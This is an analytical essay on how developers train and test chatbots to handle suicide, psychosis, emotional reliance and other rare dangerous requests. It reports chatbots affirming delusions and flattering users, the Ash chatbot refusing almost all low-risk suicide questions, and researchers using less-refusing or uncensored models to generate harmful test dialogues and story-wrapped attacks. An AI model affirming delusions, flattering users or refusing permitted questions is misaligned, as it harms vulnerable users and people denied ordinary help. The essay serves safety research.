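On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers its work on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. For these areas the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad ways to respond. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an attachment that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations. These taxonomies work much like a behaviour specification for a narrow subject. OpenAI checked its definitions with outside experts, trained the model further, changed the product and measured the results.

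More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health. Others analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from several models or gave general advice, and one person could do more than one of these tasks. The ideal responses are the closest thing to demonstrations in this case. OpenAI doesn't say how many the clinicians wrote, or whether it trained the model to copy them, used them to grade the model's own answers or used them in some other way.

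The company measured the change in three ways:

| Area | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by experts | Compliance in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 | Estimated reduction in undesired answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% and 97% | about 80% |

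The expert results rest on more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They compare the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The German technology site heise noted in *ChatGPT* that the reason for this switch was unclear. The switch makes the figures hard to reconcile. In the automated tests on psychosis and mania, failures fell by about 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the experts found a reduction of 39%. Perhaps GPT-4o had handled such conversations better than the August version of GPT-5, or perhaps the experts noticed faults that the automated grader missed. Expert ratings of the August version would make it easier to distinguish these explanations.

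The automated scores also call for caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and the company built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The August model was therefore bound to score low, and neither its 27% nor its successor's 92% measures performance in ordinary conversations. Scores also rose in categories with no obvious connection to mental health. The score for sexually exploitative content, for example, rose from 0.785 to 0.910. The update may have included other safety training, or the effect of the mental health work may have spread to these categories.

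Figures from real use are the most relevant but come from the least controlled comparisons. Besides training the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI states that its 65% estimate for suicide and self-harm covers the period when it introduced both the improved model and additional safeguards. As with Claude, nobody trained a copy of the model without the new data, so the effect of that data can't be isolated.

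### When experts disagree about the answer

The clinicians often disagreed about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI puts the agreement between them at 71% to 77%, which sounds higher than it is because two people who judged at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report 83.3% agreement between expert majorities and an automated judge, with a kappa of 0.667, which implies chance agreement of 50%. If chance agreement were also 50% for OpenAI's clinicians, their 71% to 77% agreement would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If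 they had called only a fifth of the responses undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI hasn't published the share of responses they called undesirable, so the true value could lie in either range.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from carelessness or different readings of the instructions, but clinicians also disagree about the substance. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a background paper for a workshop by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that the industry has not agreed on what an appropriate response to a crisis is. Clinicians debate how far they should assess a person's risk. Someone they label low-risk may soon act on suicidal thoughts that the person never mentioned, while a high-risk label may lead to needless harm in the mental health system. Even referral to a helpline frightens some people,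 because it could lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay.

A short message also leaves out facts that a clinician would want. Past behaviour is the strongest predictor of suicide, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and a chatbot usually has no access to it. Two clinicians who read the same message may imagine different people and give different recommendations, each correct for the person imagined.

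In one of OpenAI's published examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model replies that nothing in the sky can do that, gives five steps for calming down, explains how stress can make ordinary things feel hostile, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a doctor. It asks what frightens the user most only at the end. One clinician might approve of this reply, while another might want a much shorter one that first asks whether the user is safe and has slept, and leaves the argument about aircraft for later.

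Agreement of about 74% is consistent with every response dividing the clinicians roughly 85 to 15. Some responses surely divide them more and others hardly at all, but under this simplification about one clinician in seven would reject a response that most of the others accepted. A single demonstration of "the correct response" would therefore often represent one defensible choice among several.

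SFT handles such choices badly. Suppose three of four clinicians answer a message by asking directly about suicide, and the fourth first asks what happened that day. The model's loss is lowest if it asks directly in about three-quarters of its responses and takes the other approach in the rest. It then varies its response to the same message at random, without having learned when either approach is better. If the developer collects only one answer per message, the data doesn't show the disagreement, and the model learns the preferences of whichever clinician received that message.

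A developer can do better by finding out why the clinicians disagree. If the answer depends on a missing fact, such as an earlier suicide attempt, the developer can write two scenarios that differ only in that fact. If the clinicians have different styles, the developer can have several of them review each response, keep a variety of those that nearly everyone accepts, and drop any that a substantial minority thinks harmful. A grading guide can require what the clinicians agree on, such as not confirming a delusion, and leave the rest open. The graded answers in Anthropic's relationship training allow this flexibility, whereas a fixed demonstration trains the model on particular words.

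Disagreement among the experts also makes improvement harder to measure. If each expert misjudged 15% of responses at random, a real fall in bad answers from 40% to 10% would look like a fall from about 43% to 22%. The measured reduction would be about half instead of three-quarters. Real disagreements aren't random, so this is only an illustration, but they may partly explain why the experts found smaller gains than the automated tests showed.

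### Outside tests

Outside criticism soon followed the October update. Information for Practice's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?* excerpts a Guardian report in which Nick Haber, an AI researcher at Stanford, doubted that chatbots would reliably follow such updates. He cited OpenAI's earlier difficulty in stopping a model from complimenting users too much. On 30 November 2025 the Guardian reported psychologists' warnings about ChatGPT-5 after a role-play test. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the chatbot affirmed delusions and encouraged dangerous behaviour. Role-play can show that such failures still happen, but it can't measure whether they had become 39% or 65% less common.

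By August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce had simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants released since May 2024. More than 30 clinical experts helped it define and validate 14 behaviours to score. Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which should make the invented users more realistic than most simulated ones.

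GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of these conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as helping with a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the chatbot apps were generally no safer than the same models outside the apps, which suggests that much of the improvement is in the models themselves. But models from several companies improved, so the result is little evidence that any one company's training data was responsible.

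Other 2026 studies are more mixed. *K-Bench* (2026), which compared its synthetic patients with real conversations between people and AI, found that current models can do remarkably well when risk emerges gradually over up to 20 turns. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. These findings are compatible with each other and with Transluce's finding that newer models connect users with human support more often than older ones did, because a model can improve a great deal on that measure and still fail often.

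The subject of a conversation also matters. A year after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, ChatGPT had better safeguards for questions about suicide and self-harm, but Northeastern University researchers concluded that AI was still a liability for most other conditions (Mello-Klein, *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*). This pattern would be unsurprising if developers had built most of their scenarios around emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have focused on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance. The company developed its new benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else, as in the daughter's message.

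In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. By September, its tests of GPT-6 Astra included conversations that reveal an intention to self-harm only when read as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on these.

### Good audits and poor recoveries

The same model can look very different in synthetic tests and in real conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published sycophancy results from both. In its synthetic audits, which ran for dozens of exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. On Petri, the public version of these audits, they also scored better than every other leading model that Anthropic tested.

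The company then prefilled the models with older conversations that users had shared. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Prefilled conversations about suicide and self-harm produced a very different result:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm, synthetic conversations | Suicide and self-harm, prefilled real conversations | Sycophancy, prefilled real conversations |
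|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reported | not reported | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56% | 36% | not reported |

(All figures are the share of appropriate responses, so higher is better.)

Anthropic attributes the low sycophancy scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks that probably explains the model's lower score. The order of the three models' scores fits this explanation. It also means that the company accepted some of the poor result to make the model more pleasant to talk to. A developer who trained only to raise the 10% could end up with an assistant that contradicts people for no good reason.

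The tests also measure different abilities. An audit begins with an empty conversation, so the model continues from its own replies, and if it avoids flattery from the start, it never has to retract any. A prefilled conversation contains replies from an older model, which may have praised the user's plan for twenty messages. To do well, the model being tested has to change direction and perhaps retract what it appears to have said. A model could be very good at avoiding mistakes but very bad at correcting them. Ordinary demonstrations would produce this combination because they contain no mistakes to correct.

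But prefilling can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of the prefilled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Signs of danger may give the model a clear reason to change course, which it lacks when a user is enjoying too much praise. The company also chose the two sets of conversations differently. It selected the first for users who had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. For sycophancy, it used a broad set of older conversations without filtering for inappropriate replies, so some may have contained little or nothing to correct. How the grader scored those conversations could greatly affect the 10% figure.

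For the same reason, the December figures can't serve as a baseline for Opus 4.7. The April test used conversations in which the classifier had rated an earlier model as definitely sycophantic, and measured how often the new model was sycophantic in them.

The December comparison changes two things, since the audits are invented and start from the first message, while the prefilled conversations are real and start partway through. A developer could test these differences separately by prefilling a model with invented conversations full of flattery, and by giving it only the opening messages of the real ones. If Opus 4.5 recovered just as rarely in the invented conversations, the difficulty would be recovery itself, and invented scenarios that begin with a bad reply could be used to train it. If it recovered much more often in them, the invented scenarios would be missing something that real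 users do.

Artificial tests can also show a decline that doesn't appear in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in two offline tests. The score fell from 0.923 to 0.895 on difficult examples drawn from production, and from 0.920 to 0.911 in simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies. But when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The offline tests consist of unusually hard cases, so the additional failures could be too rare to notice in ordinary traffic. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate the discrepancy.

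## Rare and dangerous requests

A model most needs good demonstrations for requests that signal danger, and these demonstrations are the hardest to collect. Such requests are rare in ordinary traffic, and some of the answers would be harmful to write down or illegal to produce. Even with enough dangerous requests, gathered or invented, training on them can make the model refuse harmless ones. Collecting more conversations helps only with rarity.

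### How many messages it takes to find one case

Suppose that a fraction p of all messages are of a certain kind and a developer draws n messages at random. The chance that none of them is of that kind is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so

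n ≈ 3 / p

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that both estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. The table applies the formula to these estimates and to a kind of request a thousand times rarer than messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

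| Kind of message | Share of messages | Sample for a 95% chance of one | Sample for an average of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thinking | 0.05% | 6,000 | 400,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 30,000 | 2 million |
| A thousand times rarer | 0.00001% | 30 million | 2 billion |

A company with ChatGPT's traffic could draw the largest of these samples, but researchers who depend on shared conversations have too few to do so. Even WildChat's million conversations would probably include no example of the rarest kind.

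Two hundred messages may also come from far fewer than 200 people, since someone in a manic episode can write dozens in a night. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is 0.07% of users in a given week, seven times the share of messages. A developer who sampled users instead of messages would need about 4,300 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one such user, but would have to search everything they wrote that week.

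By the same formula, a study that finds no failures can't rule out rare ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, whose users had agreed to the use of their data. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They found no conversation in which a person at risk of suicide failed to get crisis resources. But if n conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one in 6,700. They also found three mentions of self-injury that brought no crisis response, and there may have been more, because clinicians read only conversations that a language model had flagged and Ash's own detector had not.

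### Why most alarms are false

A developer with a lot of traffic can use a detector to search it. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems that screen messages or answers, and the best caught 93% to 96% of harmful content. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages,

- 100 have such signs, and the detector flags 95 of them;
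- 999,900 do not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only about one flagged message in 106 is a real case. In general, if r is the share of real cases that the detector catches and f the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, the share of its alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Reducing the false-positive rate f to 0.1% raises the share of alarms that are real to about one in 12. For the request that is a thousand times rarer, a detector with the original 1% rate would raise about 105,000 alarms for each real case. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases.

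It is also hard to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. BELLS-O's main set includes 300 harmless requests. By the 3/n rule, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%. The set also leaves out borderline cases, such as a novelist's message about a character's suicide, which would be harder to classify than anything in it.

A second check reduces false alarms. Ash uses a fast detector meant to miss few real cases, then a slower language model confirms or rejects each alarm. If a second detector had the same error rates as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real cases and 100 false ones would remain. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because song lyrics that fool one detector are likely to fool another.

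Detectors also affect which real cases end up in the training data. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on exchanges between young people and chatbots. When OpenAI's moderation tool flagged an exchange, it was right 91% of the time, but it caught fewer than 5% of the risky ones. Training data gathered with such a tool would contain blunt statements and few indirect ones, such as a teenager's mention of past bullying during a role-play.

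### Risks that were not on the list

Developers who invent scenarios don't have to search for real examples, but they can miss risks they haven't thought of. Yu, Liu and colleagues started with a published list of 84 risks that chatbots pose to young people. They then labelled 344 real conversations, shared by 15 people aged 13 to 21, and found seven more kinds of risk. These included young people relying too much on a chatbot to interpret their relationships, and a chatbot encouraging users to overstep boundaries. Anyone writing scenarios from the original list would probably have left these out. Conversations from a larger group would presumably reveal others.

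The real conversations covered only 66 of the 91 risks on the extended list, perhaps partly because participants chose what to share. To fill the gaps, the researchers had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each risk, specifying the young person's age, the type of chatbot and whether the conversation was a role-play. Another model, DeepSeek R1, turned the scenarios into dialogues. After the team removed dialogues that didn't show the intended risk, the generated set covered 78 of the 91 risks.

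The researchers then trained a detector on the combined data and on each part alone. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are risky, and recall is the share of risky exchanges that the detector flags.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real and generated | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Generated only | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Real only | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The generated dialogues helped the detector catch risks that were rare or absent in the real conversations, and the real conversations helped it avoid false alarms. The first effect may be overstated because nearly three-quarters of the test exchanges were also generated, which favoured training on generated data. The experiment also trained only a detector. An assistant has to respond to the person as well as recognise the risk, and dialogues that teach recognition may not contain good replies for it to learn from.

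### Models that refuse to write the scenarios

Thirteen risks still had no generated examples. Some concern how companies handle data, which a conversation can't show. For others, including the most serious forms of child abuse, the models refused every time. The researchers decided against writing these by hand, partly for ethical reasons. They had already chosen DeepSeek R1 for the dialogues because it refused less often than the alternatives.

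Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 for AfriGuard partly because other models refused. They ran into the problem again when some of the models they tried as judges blocked unsafe prompts instead of assessing the answers to them. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored variant of an open model for attacks that hide a harmful request inside a story.

A project may therefore end up using the model that refuses least often, even if another model writes more convincingly or knows the country better. Successful safety training makes a model less useful for producing safety data, and the most serious categories are likely to have the fewest examples. A company that trains its own models could presumably use a version that hasn't yet learned to refuse, but most outside researchers don't have one.

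### Answers that are dangerous to write

A developer can demonstrate a refusal without writing the dangerous answer. The request can be short and contain no technical detail. The reply declines and perhaps offers something else. A reviewer with no special knowledge can check the demonstration.

A partly helpful reply is much harder to write. Suppose a farmer finds old tins of a banned pesticide in a barn and asks how it harms people. A good answer would describe the symptoms of poisoning, say when to call for help and explain who will collect the tins. It would leave out anything that could help someone make the chemical or use it as a weapon. A writer who isn't a toxicologist might leave out a warning the farmer needs, or include a detail that looks harmless but isn't. An expert has to decide where the answer should end for each subject. The clinicians who wrote ideal responses for OpenAI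 did similar work for mental health.

Waibl and colleagues had genuinely harmful answers generated for their tests but lacked the expertise to check whether the claims in them were true. That was reasonable for testing detectors, which only have to identify the kind of answer, but it would not be enough for a demonstration meant to show a model where to stop. The team also found that automatic rewording sometimes removed an answer's caveats and made it more harmful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a model to rewrite draft answers, so on a dangerous subject the expert would need to review the rewritten version.

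Some of the methods described earlier need bad answers as well as good ones. Zhang and colleagues had their model write two failing answers for every task, and training that compares better and worse responses also needs both. For a request about a biological or chemical weapon, a realistic failing answer could itself be dangerous, and anyone who obtained the dataset would have it. Even a grading rubric can reveal dangerous details if it lists exactly which ones a reply must omit. A developer can write a broader rule, such as excluding production methods altogether, but some chemists with legitimate questions will then get less help than they should.

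### What the law allows

With child sexual abuse material, developers face legal limits too. In the UK it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. Writing as a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce these images, or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

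Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to change that by allowing the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. The list includes possessing written guidance on abusing children, so the defence could cover tests of text as well as images. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

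The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise particular testers. As of August 2026 there was no sign that they had. A new offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create abuse images, but it was not yet in force.

Authorised testers may still have no protection when they prepare training data. The Act defines the permitted activity as testing whether a technology has been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether someone could use it to do so. It doesn't mention training a model to respond better. Writing a plain-text refusal should seldom require prohibited material, but without testing, a developer can't find out which requests the model still wrongly fulfils, and therefore which demonstrations are missing.

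In September 2025, no federal law in the United States protected this kind of adversarial testing, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Arkansas had an exemption for adversarial testing, but it did not protect testers from stricter federal law. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, told Mithani that the organisation would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review the material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, proposed a narrow legal safe harbour limited to a company's employees and contractors, because offenders might otherwise pose as testers.

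### Over-refusal and partial answers

When dangerous requests are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of an assistant's refusals wrong. If one message in 10,000 calls for a refusal and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it refuses about 100 harmless messages for each dangerous one it could stop.

Adding dangerous examples to a dataset can raise that error rate. In the YouthSafe data, 23% of the real exchanges were risky, and adding generated exchanges raised the share to 61%. The change suited a detector that had to learn many kinds of risk, but an assistant trained on a similar mix might treat any teenager's mention of a relationship or a bad mood as a sign of danger.

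The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a parent's question about how adults groom children online, and to answer them in full.

Some requests remain ambiguous however closely the model reads them. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes it as teaching the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, which may mean giving a partial or high-level answer instead of unsafe detail. Misjudging someone's intentions then matters less, because a general answer still gives an innocent person something useful and helps a dangerous person less than a full answer would. But the writer of a partial answer has to know the subject well enough to leave out the unsafe details, which isn't necessary for writing a safe refusal.

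Stamatis and colleagues tested three GPT-5 models and Ash on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. They asked each question 100 times and had GPT-4o judge whether the model answered it directly.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers, GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Direct answers, Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 27% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 18% |
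| High | 34–79% | 0% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0.2% |

The GPT-5 models answered fewer questions as the risk rose, except that GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to more of the high-risk questions (79%) than the medium-risk ones. GPT-5 answered 34% of the high-risk questions and GPT-5.2 answered 56%, so newer models were not steadily more cautious. Ash hardly ever answered even the safest questions. It is meant for emotional support and may have good reason to ask about the person first, but a general assistant that behaved this way would refuse far too often.

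These figures don't show how well partial answers work. Replies counted only as direct or not, so a direct reply might have stopped at a sensible point or gone well past it. Some of the medium-risk questions are also requests for help with suicidal thoughts, and a direct reply may be the best response to those.

### New kinds of harm

Nobody can demonstrate every dangerous request, so a model's safety depends heavily on whether it applies what it learned from one kind of harm to another. The YouthSafe tests offer some evidence on this from harm detectors. Existing detectors that had learned general categories such as violence and hate speech missed between 57% and 100% of cases involving risks to a young person's social development or learning.

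One of them, Aegis, could accept new categories in its instructions. It caught 45% of the risky exchanges with its original categories and 66% when given written definitions of the youth risks. After Yu, Liu and colleagues trained it on their examples, it caught 89%. The definitions alone accounted for about half of the improvement. Documents had likewise only partly taught the shipping clerk the rules that weren't demonstrated. The 89% is probably inflated, because the test exchanges came from the same sources as the training examples.

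Ash, an assistant whose safety training emphasised suicide and self-injury, also did well on prompts about eating disorders and substance use. It produced harmful content 8.4% of the time on eating disorders and 9.9% on substance use, compared with 54.0% and 45.0% for general-purpose AI. The safety training may have transferred to these subjects, or it may have included them. The scores may also reflect a general reluctance to answer, since an assistant that avoids harmless questions will avoid many harmful ones too.

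### New languages

AfriGuard allows a more direct comparison because its requests exist both in English and in ten African languages. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score models' responses from 0 to 100 for safety and for language quality.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
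| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The judge belongs to the same family as the top model, which may have raised that model's score. Still, the model that wrote the African languages best kept almost all of its safe behaviour, while the two that wrote them worst lost more than half their safety score. A weak model may not understand the request, or it may understand but be unable to write a proper refusal.

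Azime and colleagues also describe "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to give harmful help only because its reply is garbled, incomplete or off topic. A test that counted only harmful answers would score this as safe. If the model later improved in Wolof or Twi without further safety training, it might start to answer the same harmful requests competently.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on AfriGuard's requests and responses. In African languages, one model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for telling safe requests from unsafe ones rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, even though its demonstrations contained only requests and suitable replies, with no safety labels. The other model improved mainly in English, from 41.8% to 82.0%, but got worse at naming the type of harm.

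None of the test scenarios appeared in the training data, so the models had learned something that applied to new situations. But the test scenarios covered the same ten categories of harm and the same languages as the training data, and Grok 3 had written both sets. To test transfer to a new kind of harm, the researchers would have to leave a whole category, such as fraud, out of the demonstrations and test the model on it. Leaving out Swahili as well would show whether the model did much worse when both the category and the language were new.

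### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation got longer, because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. Two months later the company reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which were based on real situations and selected because models were likely to fail in them.

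OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether the 95% refers to whole conversations or individual replies. If 95% of conversations contained no failure, that is a good result on hard cases. The figure is much less reassuring if it refers to replies, because if each reply independently had a 5% chance of failing, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would contain no failure.

Demonstrations of a single exchange don't show signs of suicidal thinking that appear late in a long conversation, and real examples are rare. If one in a hundred messages with such signs came that late, a developer would have to draw about 600,000 messages at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.
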